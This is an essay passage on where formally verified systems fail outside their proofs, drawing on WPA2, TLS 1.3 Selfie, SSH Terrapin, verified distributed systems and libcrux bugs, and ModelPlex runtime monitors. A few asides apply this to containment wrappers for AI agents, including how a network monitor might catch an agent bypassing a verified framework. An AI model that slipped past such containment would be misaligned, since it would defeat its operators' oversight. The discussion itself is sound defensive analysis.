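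The main repair was a simple rule that a device must not reset the counter of a key it is already using. Getting the repairs right took longer, because the standards body adopted a slightly different measure, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around both that measure and their own earlier suggestions.

### Selfie and the machine that talked to itself

Version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, came out in 2018, after researchers had published several formal analyses of the drafts. A server usually identifies itself with a certificate, but two machines that already share a secret, called a pre-shared key, can authenticate each other with that key instead.

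*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), by Nadim Kobeissi, explains the reasoning behind this mode, which is that each side can safely assume it is talking to the other because only the client and the server know the key. In the same year, *Selfie*, by Drucker and Gueron, showed that this reasoning fails if one machine acts as both client and server with the same key. An attacker on the network can send the machine's own messages back to it, and the machine will accept them as coming from its partner, because the check establishes only that a message came from someone who holds the key, and the machine holds it too.

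Suppose two servers, Alice and Bob, back up each other's files. Alice sends Bob a request to store a copy of a file, but an attacker sends the request back to Alice. Alice's server program accepts it and confirms that it has stored the file. Alice then records that Bob holds a copy, although both copies are on Alice's disk. The attacker learns no secrets, but the file is lost if that disk fails. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the basic effect on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS. A machine set up to contact a second machine completed the whole handshake with itself.

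Whether a system is open to this attack depends on how its operator hands out keys. If Alice uses one key to contact Bob and Bob uses another to contact her, a message returned to its sender fails the check. Another remedy is to name the sender and receiver in each message. Because operators hand out keys differently, two companies can run identical TLS software and only one may be vulnerable. Effect exclusivity in the verified agent framework could likewise hold for one operator and fail for another running the same software. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, later specified a way to import pre-shared keys and included an appendix on Selfie.

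Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas (2021), in *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, report that Drucker and Gueron found the Selfie attack by identifying a gap in the security proofs. This supports the view that a proof focuses doubt on its assumptions, since they examined the assumptions and found a false one, but they did so after the protocol's release.

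### SSH and the length of a packet

Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers. It splits data into packets, each of which starts with a number giving its length and ends with a code that reveals tampering. SSH originally encrypted the length along with the rest, so the receiver had to decrypt the length to find the end of the packet before it could check for tampering.

In 2002, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre showed that SSH as specified had a theoretical weakness, and proved that several modified versions were secure even against an attacker who submits altered packets. Seven years later, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, compared the proof's model of decryption with OpenSSH, which then accounted for over 80% of SSH installations together with its derivatives:

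| | In the model | In OpenSSH |
|---|---|---|
| What the receiver decrypts | A complete packet | Pieces, as they arrive |
| The length | Does not appear | Decides how much more data the receiver waits for |
| Failures | One error message | Several kinds, which an outsider can tell apart |

The amount of data OpenSSH waited for therefore depended on data it had just decrypted, so an attacker could learn part of a secret message by watching how the server behaved. The attack recovered 14 bits with a probability of 1 in 16,384, or 32 bits with a probability of 1 in 262,144, and every attempt broke the connection. Against an unmodified server, the researchers recovered 14 bits several times but never 32. The practical danger is small, but a secure cipher should not leak any part of a message this way.

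OpenSSH was running the original design of SSH, so the attack did not show a proved version failing in the field. However, Albrecht and colleagues showed that the obvious way of building one of the proved versions would also have been vulnerable. Three other proved versions resisted the attack, including one that uses an encryption method called counter mode. OpenSSH made its error messages uniform, added further countermeasures in version 5.2, and changed its default preference to counter mode.

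### Which of these were false premises about the world?

None of the three cases involved code that broke a verified specification, or a faulty proof tool. That leaves two of the four sources of failure:

| Case | What was missing | Source of failure |
|---|---|---|
| WPA2 | A guarantee that installing a key never resets its counter | The specification misses the intention |
| Selfie | A guarantee that nobody uses one key in both roles | False premise about the world |
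| SSH | The receiver's behaviour before a packet is complete | The specification misses the intention |

Only Selfie clearly exploited a false premise about the world. In the other two cases, the model left out behaviour that the protocol's own rules allowed or required. How to classify the WPA2 failure depends on which proof one starts from. The handshake theorem guaranteed only a secret key, but users wanted their traffic to be secret, so the specification was too weak. If one starts from the encryption proof instead, the failure came from a false premise, because the proof's written assumption about counters did not hold.

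The fault in SSH is harder to locate, but it seems to lie in a specification that described decryption as a single step. One could instead blame the interface code that collects data from the network and passes it to the decryption routine, but the standard made that code's behavior necessary.

The distinction affects who has to act. A standards body can correct missing behaviour once for everyone who installs the update, but an operator has to check the key assignments at each site, and again whenever somebody adds a machine.

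### Did later proofs absorb these cases?

Defenders of protocol proofs have two replies. One is that no proof can cover everything, so researchers rightly start with the worst dangers. In *selfie attack*, a message to a mailing list, Kobeissi (2019) argued that formal verification had unsurprisingly missed Selfie because it had concentrated on attacks with much more damaging effects. Kobeissi had co-written one of the analyses of TLS 1.3, so he was partly defending his own work, but those priorities are reasonable. They do little to help an operator who read "mutual authentication" in a theorem and took the phrase literally.

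The other reply is that researchers account for each discovered gap in the next model, which makes the proofs stronger. This is largely true for WPA2. Cremers and colleagues built a model that included the counters, repeated messages and sleep mode that later attacks had exploited. They also assumed a stronger attacker than exists in reality, one who learns the key whenever two different messages share a key and a counter value. Without the repairs to the protocol, the Tamarin prover finds the known attacks. With two of the repairs, it proves that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. The proof uses around 70 intermediate results, and its automatic part runs in about two hours.

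This was the first security argument for the repaired protocol, 15 years after the original proof. It also rules out many attacks that nobody had tried. It does not cover such things as timing leaks and mistakes in particular products. One such mistake, known as Kr00k, made certain Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device had disconnected. The argument also leaves open whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall a group key, which could let the attacker replay old broadcast messages.

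Drucker and Gueron announced the Selfie attack and supplied an enhanced model in the same paper. The model adds the assumptions TLS 1.3 needs and changes the security claims to match. Writing the premise down closes the gap in the proof, but an operator who has never heard of the premise can still give one key to a machine that acts as both client and server.

SSH is the least reassuring case, because many servers kept running old, vulnerable software after the proofs improved. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, proved counter mode secure in a model that accounts for message length and for data arriving in pieces. They wrote that the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues (2016), in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, extended this approach to three newer ways of encrypting SSH traffic. They also found that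 OpenSSH's repair of the original method still leaked information through the time the server took to check a packet. They counted over a million servers, about 6% of those they found, that were still open to the 2009 attack or a variant of it.

The 2016 proofs also rested on a false premise, that both sides' packet counters are at zero when encryption begins. SSH numbers its packets so that the receiver can notice if one goes missing, but it started counting during the unencrypted handshake and did not reset the counters when encryption began. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, showed that an attacker could insert harmless optional messages into the handshake to shift the receiver's count, then delete the same number of encrypted packets without either side noticing. In one application, this turned off a defence against attackers who study the timing of keystrokes.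 The attack affected two of the three newer methods, and 71.6% of SSH servers supported at least one affected method.

According to Bäumer and colleagues, this assumption is apparent only from a separate document containing the detailed descriptions of the encryption schemes, which the 2016 paper omits. The same assumption was already in the work of Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, so it had remained through two rounds of proofs and the repairs between them.

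This time the engineers changed the protocol to fit the proof. *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) describes the repair, which sets the counters to zero when encryption begins and forbids optional messages before that point. Client and server have to agree to use it, so it doesn't protect connections between a patched server and an unpatched client. By February 2024, 28 suppliers had published patches.

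In September 2026, Schwenk and colleagues modeled the Terrapin attack by letting the attacker choose the starting count. They examined eight ways of encrypting SSH traffic. Four are insecure against an attacker who sees only encrypted data, and only one, AES-GCM, remains secure if the attacker can also choose some of the messages. The 2023 paper had called some of the four hard to exploit, because the damaged data usually makes the application fail. The new model leaves applications out and counts those methods as broken. They also found a new attack on an older method that Terrapin had not affected. The model covers only a single channel in one direction, after both sides have agreed on a key.

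TLS 1.3 avoided the mistake that Terrapin exploited in SSH because a researcher pointed it out while the protocol was still a draft. In 2015, Cédric Fournet wrote to the TLS working group on behalf of miTLS, a project to build a verified implementation. He described how an attacker might shift the packet counts and cut off the start of a connection. The group changed the draft so that the counters return to zero when encryption begins. SSH made the same change eight years later.

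## How often did faults in verified systems lie outside what was proved?

The failures of WPA2, TLS and SSH show what can go wrong outside what was proved, but not how often, because these cases are well known for having failed. A better estimate requires searching verified software for faults of every kind and recording where each one lay. Two studies have done roughly that, one for distributed systems and one for cryptographic libraries.

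### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so the service keeps running if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol that keeps the copies in agreement even when messages get lost or arrive twice. Programmers find these protocols hard to implement, which makes them a good target for proofs.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet has 34,000 lines of code, Verdi 54,000 and Chapar 20,000. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and specifications, testing the programs under simulated network and disk faults, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols and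 found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 11 | A server crashes, hangs or returns wrong data |
| Verification tools | 3 | An incorrect program can pass as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | A program without the intended property can pass as verified |
| Protocols | 0 | |

In one interface bug, Verdi's server read each client request with a single call to the operating system, although networks often deliver a message in pieces. The server crashed when it tried to interpret a partial request. In another, Verdi used line breaks to separate commands without checking whether a client's data contained any. A client could therefore hide a second command in the name of an entry it asked to read, and later requests would get the wrong answers.

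Chapar is supposed to guarantee that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. Suppose Ann stores "NA" in an entry and then replaces it with "Request". Ben reads the request and stores "Reply" in another entry. If the network delivers Ann's first message twice, a server may apply it again and overwrite "Request" with "NA". Carla then sees Ben's reply but not Ann's request. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its interface code used UDP, which may lose or repeat packets.

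One of the 11 bugs is hard to classify. When a Verdi server that was more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of stack memory, which a program uses to track unfinished function calls. The crash occurred in a function that Coq had generated from verified code. The proof covers what the function computes but not how much memory it uses. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a fault in the environment where the interface code runs.

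Neither specification bug harmed the running programs. IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. If a client sends "add 1 to the counter" and the network delivers the message twice, most users would expect the counter to go up by only one. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but when the researchers changed seven lines to disable the safeguard, the program still passed verification. The other bug was in a small client program for Chapar, in which one person uploads a photo and then posts the message "Uploaded". The program was meant to check that anyone who sees the message can also see the photo, but it checked that a message reading "Uploaded" was not empty. That check passes without showing anything about the photo, much as the rule about an empty list of tool calls passed without showing anything useful in Moon and Varshney's trial.

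The tool bugs are more alarming. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and ignored a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, the build program would therefore accept any program, even one that asserted "false". A second bug did make the prover crash, because the IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so a developer could have seen every proof "pass" without the prover having checked anything. A third bug made Dafny report success after a user interrupted it. None of these bugs was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

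Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. Verified code breaks its specification only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides the first. In interface code, a single mistake is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet, which has the fewest unverified parts of the three systems, had no interface bugs.

### The developers' replies and the test kit

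Verdi's developers had already fixed two of the 16 bugs, and the developers of the three systems confirmed the other 14. IronFleet's developers did not accept that the missing exactly-once rule was a bug, because they understood their specification's consistency property differently. They added a comment to the code to clarify the limit.

Chapar's developers replied that their system guarantees consistency if the network has the properties they had stated. This is correct, but the program used UDP, which does not have those properties. The developers suggested either changing the program, for example by adding acknowledgements or giving up UDP, or extending the model to cover messages that arrive out of order.

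The researchers turned their methods into a test kit called PK, which tests the things a proof takes for granted and leaves the verified code alone. It works in four ways:

- Small test programs call Verdi's interface code directly and check that messages arrive unaltered and that the log survives a restart. Time limits catch servers that hang.
- A fault generator between the program and the operating system repeats and reorders packets, cuts disk writes short, and returns errors that programmers rarely see but the operating system may return.
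- For specifications, a tool disables random pieces of the program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require the missing piece. Rediscovering the gap in IronFleet took an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on which function the tool was altering.
- For verification tools, the kit deliberately makes verification fail in various ways and checks that the tools report it.

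PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the pointless check in the photo program, and Dafny's false report of success after an interruption. Since the researchers based PK on bugs they had already found, the figure doesn't predict how many unknown bugs PK would detect in another system.

### Do 12 protocol bugs in 555 reports show that proofs work?

Fonseca and colleagues also sampled bug reports from four widely used unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They took confirmed reports from a single year and left out minor ones. Of the 555 bugs in the sample, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Another 230 were in single-machine storage and 160 were in management tools.

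The researchers warn against comparing the totals, 0 out of 16 and 12 out of 555. The unverified systems have far more features and users. The researchers also searched for the 16 bugs themselves but took the 555 from existing reports.

The arithmetic gives another reason for caution. Protocol bugs make up 2.2% of the 555. If they made up the same share of the bugs in verified systems, the chance of finding none among 16 would be

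(1 − 0.022)¹⁶ ≈ 0.70

So zero was the most likely result even if the proofs had made no difference to that share. The search itself is better evidence for the proofs. People who knew where protocol bugs tend to occur spent months looking for them in three verified systems and found none, whereas each of the four mature unverified systems had at least one confirmed in a year.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries

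The second study concerns software that is already in products. Cryspen, a company that specialises in formal verification, developed libcrux, a cryptographic library in the programming language Rust. The messaging app Signal uses its implementation of ML-KEM, a way of agreeing on a key that should resist quantum computers. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. (According to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026), the company spun off its cryptographic engineering as CE Labs in June 2026, so some accounts use that name for the same software.)

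The table lists the nine faults in unverified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, gives technical details of eight of them in its posts *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) and *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026). Another researcher had reported one of those eight, the first in the table, in 2025.

| What went wrong | Mistake in the code |
|---|---|
| The same starting data gave different keys on different machines | Substitute code for a missing processor instruction passed on the wrong arguments |
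| Signal's software failed to decrypt some messages | Versions of the code for different processors disagreed about the order of bytes |
| An attacker could make a key predictable | The code left out a check that the standard requires |
| A value meant for one use could repeat | A 32-bit counter went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages |
| Anyone could turn a valid signature into a second valid one | The code didn't restrict signatures to one standard form |
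| Some keys had 5 fewer bits of randomness | The code applied a step too early |
| One malformed message crashed the program | A wrapper discarded an error instead of passing it on |
| The program accepted invalid ML-DSA signatures | A limit was about twice as large as it should have been |
| The program accepted malformed ML-DSA signatures | A check used the previous count instead of the current one |

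ML-DSA is a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. In its smallest version, the numbers in one part of a signature must be below 130,994. The library's code for checking signatures compared them with 262,066 instead. The signature format can't represent a number above 131,072, so this check never rejected anything. The library's signing code used the right limit.

The crash shows that a verified component can't prevent failures in careless code around it. The verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a malformed message, but the unverified wrapper then stopped the whole program. The file already contained the line that would have handled the error properly, but someone had commented it out.

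### Wrong specifications for correct programs

The four faults in specifications and proofs had a different effect. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes three of them, all in ML-KEM. To save space, ML-KEM squeezes numbers between 0 and 3,328 into *d* bits and later expands them again. Expanding a squeezed number *y* means calculating 3329*y*/2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides and then dropping the remainder:

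⌊(3329y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification added 1,664 (half of 3,329, rounded down), which belongs in the compression formula. With *d* = 4, it gave 312 instead of 208 for *y* = 1, and 104 instead of 0 for *y* = 0. The program used the right formula.

In the second fault, which was similar, the specification for encryption added numbers in two incompatible forms because it left out a conversion that the program included. The third was a false lemma, which stated that a function's outputs always fit in one bit, when the function produces 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4,095.

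All three faults survived because the build settings made the verifier accept the relevant proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the program matched the wrong definition. That seems mistaken for the first two faults, where the program and the specification gave different answers. An attempt to prove that they agreed should have failed, and somebody would then have found the error in the specification.

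Symbolic Software found the fourth fault in the specification of a multiplication instruction. The definition takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, but calculates *x* × *x*, so it gives 9 for 3 × 0. This contradicts facts about multiplication that the same file states without proof, such as that multiplying by zero gives zero. Zave and Jackson's consistency proof is meant to catch this kind of contradiction. Running the proofs would not have exposed it, because another setting hid the definition from the verifier. The real instruction multiplies correctly, so this fault could not produce a wrong signature either.

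### Cryspen's reply

On 12 February 2026, Cryspen's chief research scientist responded to Symbolic Software's first findings in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two bugs in unverified code, one of which he had introduced himself. He pointed out that libcrux was a young, pre-release library, that not all of it was verified, and that its documentation listed what was proved. He added that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

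All four faults in specifications and proofs became public after that date, three of them within five days and the fourth on 19 February, so the sentence was not a reply to them. It is no longer true if "verified code" includes the specifications and lemmas on which the proofs rest. If the term means only programs whose proofs somebody has checked, the four faults don't refute the sentence, because none of them made a program compute the wrong result.

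The documentation is harder to defend. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described the ML-KEM code as "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence". According to Symbolic Software, a status page also listed the file with the false lemma as fully verified, although a comment in the file indicated a weaker check. Bhargavan wrote that any change to the library must pass verification again, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the slow proofs. Both statements can be true, because a run with the default settings accepts the slow proofs without checking them. A user who read "verified" on the status page could not easily find this out.

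Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Amazon handled them differently, by documenting what it had proved, running the proofs automatically and stating clearly what they covered.

### HACL*, CompCert and other deployed systems

Bhargavan also described the longer record of a library called HACL*, which Firefox and Linux both draw on. Its developers wrote and verified 245,000 lines in F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, and generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from them. Another 1,800 lines of C, little more than 1% of the C and assembly code, connect the library to particular platforms. Between 2017 and 2026, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines, for instance in the code that handles byte order on different processors.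 Bhargavan did not give total bug counts, and he helped to develop the library, but his account agrees with what seL4's developers report about their kernel.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published the results of testing 11 compilers with randomly generated programs. Fonseca and colleagues report that this work found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Yang and colleagues noted that they had found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler but none in those of CompCert, which its developers had proved correct.

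None of these records gives a rate of failure in service. Nor do Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), who surveyed more than 30 verified systems in use in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*. They identified 65 candidates by searching the literature and sending a questionnaire to many research and industry groups. The final list includes CompCert, HACL* and seL4, as well as software for aircraft, an airport shuttle train and a nuclear power station. They describe each system by ten criteria, such as what was proved, with which tools and at what cost, but not by the number of faults found after deployment. They also avoid the word "bug-free". For proprietary systems, they often had to rely on documents by the developers, who have little reason to publish fault counts.

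### The two studies together

Together, the two detailed studies give 29 faults:

| Where the fault lay | Fonseca and colleagues | Kobeissi | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code outside the proof | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Specifications or proofs | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 13 | 29 |

About 69% of the faults were in code outside the proof. A few faults could be classified differently. The stack overflow in Verdi occurred in code generated from verified code, so it could have its own row, which would reduce the number of faults in code outside the proof from 20 to 19. The false lemma about 12-bit numbers passed because of the build settings, so it could count as a tool fault. IronFleet's developers would remove the missing exactly-once rule from the list. With any of these changes, most of the faults would still be in code outside the proof.

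All 20 faults in the first row affected running software by crashing it, corrupting data or weakening its security. The other nine had no such effect, but they could let a wrong program pass as verified. Nobody showed that this had happened.

"Code outside the proof" covers two different things. In Verdi and Chapar, it was mostly a thin layer connecting a verified protocol to the network and the disk. In libcrux, it included central functions that nobody had finished verifying. Symbolic Software reports that 27 modules of the ML-DSA code were on the list for verification, but the top-level code for signing and checking signatures was not. Further proof work would probably have caught the doubled limit, because the code did not match the published standard. Fonseca and colleagues likewise think verified communication code would have prevented about half of the interface bugs they found. So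 although the 20 faults lay outside what was proved, further proofs could have covered many of them.

### How many came from a false belief about the surroundings?

A false premise about the world is something else, and the table doesn't show how many faults involved one. A narrower count asks, for each bug, whether the programmer had a false belief about how the network, the operating system or the incoming data behaves. Thirteen of the 29 are candidates:

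| Bug | What the programmer took for granted | False belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi crashes on half a request | One read returns the whole request | Yes |
| Verdi runs a hidden command | Clients' data contains no line breaks | Yes |
| Verdi can't restart after a crash | A disk write happens completely or not at all | Yes |
| Verdi loses its saved data | No crash will fall between two disk operations | Yes |
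| Verdi ignores its saved data | A file that won't open doesn't exist | Yes |
| Verdi crashes on a large packet | Incoming packets fit a small buffer | Yes |
| Verdi's leading server stops answering | A packet can be any size | Yes |
| Chapar applies an update twice | The network doesn't repeat packets | Yes |
| Chapar misses an update | The network doesn't lose packets | Yes |
| Chapar sends corrupted data | A failed send leaves nothing behind in a library's buffer | Arguable |
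| Verdi's leading server runs out of stack | There is always enough stack memory | Arguable |
| hpke-rs accepts a hostile key | The other party's key is sound | Arguable |
| libcrux crashes on a malformed message | Decryption succeeds | Arguable |

The Chapar case in the lower part of the table concerns a software library, and the Verdi case concerns memory. The hpke-rs and libcrux faults look more like oversights than mistaken beliefs, because the standard specified what hpke-rs had to check, and somebody had already written the line that handled the error in libcrux. The other 16 of the 29 faults were slips, omissions, and gaps in specifications or tools, such as a doubled constant, an *x* in place of a *y*, or an unread error message.

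By this count, nine to 13 of the 29 faults (31% to 45%) came from a false assumption about the software's environment. The share depends heavily on the type of software. All nine clear cases come from distributed systems, which exchange messages and write to disks. A cryptographic function mostly does arithmetic on the data it receives, so its programmers have to assume less about its environment. A wrapper for an AI agent has more in common with distributed systems such as Verdi, because it also handles files, network connections and text from strangers.

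Even the nine clear cases are mild false premises. They concern how networks and operating systems behave everywhere, and a programmer can look most of them up in a manual and fix the code once for all users. The belief that nobody needs a file marked "temporary" is different, because it can be true on one disk and false on another.

Symbolic Software's *CE Labs’ Approach to TLS* (2026) reports five bugs beyond the 13, and one of these comes closer. Bertie is an implementation of TLS 1.3 that researchers have used in formal verification work. Its client accepted any certificate as long as the server held the matching key, without checking who had issued the certificate or whether it named the right site. An attacker could make his own certificate for a bank's website, and Bertie would set up a well-encrypted connection to the attacker. A proof that only the holder of the key can read the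 traffic would not help the bank's customer, because the proof assumes that the key belongs to the bank.

### What the counts can't show

Researchers found these bugs mostly by reading code, and few are known to have harmed anyone. The decryption failures in Signal are the clearest exception. The table counts a bug that takes 4.3 billion messages to trigger the same as one that occurs every day on certain machines.

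The samples are also small and were not random. Fonseca and colleagues chose three research prototypes and excluded faults in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. Kobeissi chose the products of one company, Cryspen, with which his firm, Symbolic Software, was in open dispute. The firm complains that Cryspen closed its proposed repairs, blocked its account and called its disclosures irresponsible, and it has since published a competitor to hpke-rs. The dispute is no reason to doubt the bugs, since anyone can read the code, and Cryspen repaired both faults in the ML-DSA signature checks in March 2026 and credited their discoverer. But an auditor who wants to show that claims are exaggerated will look where they seem weakest, so the proportions may not hold for other companies.

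Some of the faults are also related. The false lemma, the wrong rounding constant and the squared multiplication all look like copying errors that nobody corrected, and two of the specification faults entered the library in the same change. These 13 bugs from a few developers therefore provide less information than 13 from unrelated projects would.

Even if the 16 bugs in the distributed systems had been a random sample of all such bugs, finding no protocol bugs among them wouldn't show that bugs in proved protocol code are rare. If such bugs make up a share *p* of all bugs, the chance of finding none among 16 is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. The sample therefore couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, that one bug in six lies in the part that was proved. Counting the stack overflow against the verified code makes the result one in 16 and raises the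 upper limit to about 26%.

Counting known bugs also misses faults that nobody has noticed because a verification tool hides them. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F* for proof. He wrote five insecure programs that passed their tests and went through the translation without a warning. They are not in the table because he made them insecure on purpose, but they show that an accidental flaw of the same type could go undetected by both testers and the verifier.

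The most important omission for containment wrappers has a different cause, which is that the studies' method could not detect faults such as a mislabelled file, an outdated customer record or a badly adjusted sensor. Neither study found any, but that result puts no upper limit on how common they are. Someone could read the file guard's code, specification and proof for eight months without learning that a clean-up script had marked a student's only recordings "temporary". To count such faults, researchers would have to examine verified software where it is in use and compare its labels, settings and readings with the things they describe.

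## How can a premise be checked or made less important?

A system can check some premises while it runs. The best-developed method comes from control engineering. In *ModelPlex* (2016), Mitsch and Platzer use a safety proof about a model to derive a test of whether the real machine still behaves like the model.

### Does the machine still behave like its model?

Their running example is a water tank. It holds *x* litres and must never hold more than *m*. A controller sets the flow *f* in litres per second, with negative numbers for draining, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The proof requires each decision to satisfy

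−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Even if water flows in at the highest permitted rate until the next decision, the level rises by only *m* − *x*, so the tank cannot overflow.

An alarm that goes off when the level passes *m* would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex instead tests whether the model could have produced the latest change. If *x* is the last measured level and *x*⁺ the new one, the question is whether some run of the model leads from *x* to *x*⁺. A theorem prover breaks this question into simpler conditions and drops those that are always true. The conditions it can't prove in advance become the test:

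−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + ft,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0

Here *t* is the time since the last measurement. The test is plain arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate it quickly.

Passing the test extends the proof to the real tank. If the model has a run from the first state to the second and another from the second to the third, the two join into one run from the first to the third. The proof covers every run that starts at a safe level, so if every test so far has passed, the present level is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime.

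Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres, the level is 9 litres, and the controller sets the inflow every 2 seconds. It may let in up to 0.5 litres per second, and it chooses 0.4. According to the model, the level should reach 9.8 litres by the next decision. If the sensor then reads 9.9, the reading doesn't match any run of the model, and the system switches to a fail-safe action that the designers have already proved safe, such as draining the tank.

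That test examines what has already happened. ModelPlex derives two further monitors that act earlier:

- The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valve, and replaces a command that the model does not allow.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the level could become unsafe before the next decision, given a limit on how far the real tank can depart from the model. If up to 0.1 litres per second might leak in, a flow of 0.5 could bring the level to 10.2 litres, so the monitor rejects it. A flow of 0.4 could bring it to exactly 10, so the monitor allows it.

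Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with a faulty controller. After 4 seconds the controller commanded too large a flow, and the controller monitor replaced the command. Between 12 and 14 seconds a small unplanned inflow raised the level. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was permitted, but the model monitor detected it at the next measurement, and draining the tank kept it from overflowing.

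The rescue worked because the unplanned inflow was small. If a burst pipe had added 5 litres per second to the 10-litre tank, the tank would have overflowed before the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer state that no method can guarantee safety if the real system may depart from the model without limit. That a limit exists is therefore a new premise, though a weaker one than that the model is exact.

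*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), a later paper by the same researchers, explains which failures a fallback can repair. The fallback can always replace a bad command, because the command has not yet taken effect. If the physical world departs from the model, the paper's theorem guarantees a return to safety only if the fallback acts from the start of the departure, before the next measurement can reveal it. The braking monitor on a wet road has this problem, because it may not detect that the road is slippery until it brakes, and then it has no stronger action left.

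The theorem prover derived each controller monitor in under 24 seconds for the tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system. Translating a formula into machine code can also introduce errors. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a tool that produces verified programs from verified models.

An operator could check effect exclusivity in a similar way, by comparing the connections that a network device records with the events that the verified framework records. A connection without a matching event would show that the agent has a way around the framework, but by then the data would already have left. To prevent the leak, the device would have to hold each connection until it found a match, which would slow down every request.

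### Confidence in assumptions that nobody can observe

ModelPlex gives a yes-or-no answer, but a monitor often has only indirect evidence about an assumption. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate a probability instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, for example that it is safe if A₁ and A₂ both hold.
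2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and adjust it on past data. When a well-adjusted monitor outputs 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time.
3. Combine the outputs. The simplest way is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

The method was tested on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps. The verification assumed the gentler of two slopes and certain combinations of starting position and sensor noise. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and in a third of the runs a fin could get stuck. When an assumption was false, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions were worth monitoring.

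The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The score is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Car (2,002 runs) | Underwater vehicle (194 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

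Combining the monitors helped a lot for the car and a little for the vehicle. The product could still be badly overconfident. The researchers sorted its outputs into ten ranges, and in the worst one the stated confidence exceeded the actual rate of safety by about 18 percentage points in both systems. Retuning the monitors for caution removed the overconfidence for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car, where one monitor became less reliable at its highest outputs. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than to make the final decision.

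Their theorems limit the error, but the limits can be wide. If each monitor's confidence may be wrong by 0.05 and the product of the two confidences is 0.9, the theorem guarantees only a 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, chance that both assumptions hold. The theorem also requires that the two assumptions be independent once the combined confidence is known, and the researchers proved the limits for only two monitors.

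Adjusting a monitor also requires past cases where someone knows whether the premise held. A simulator supplies thousands of these. To get such cases for the premise that nobody needs a file marked "temporary", an operator would have to ask the files' owners.

### A sensor that is wrong by a constant amount

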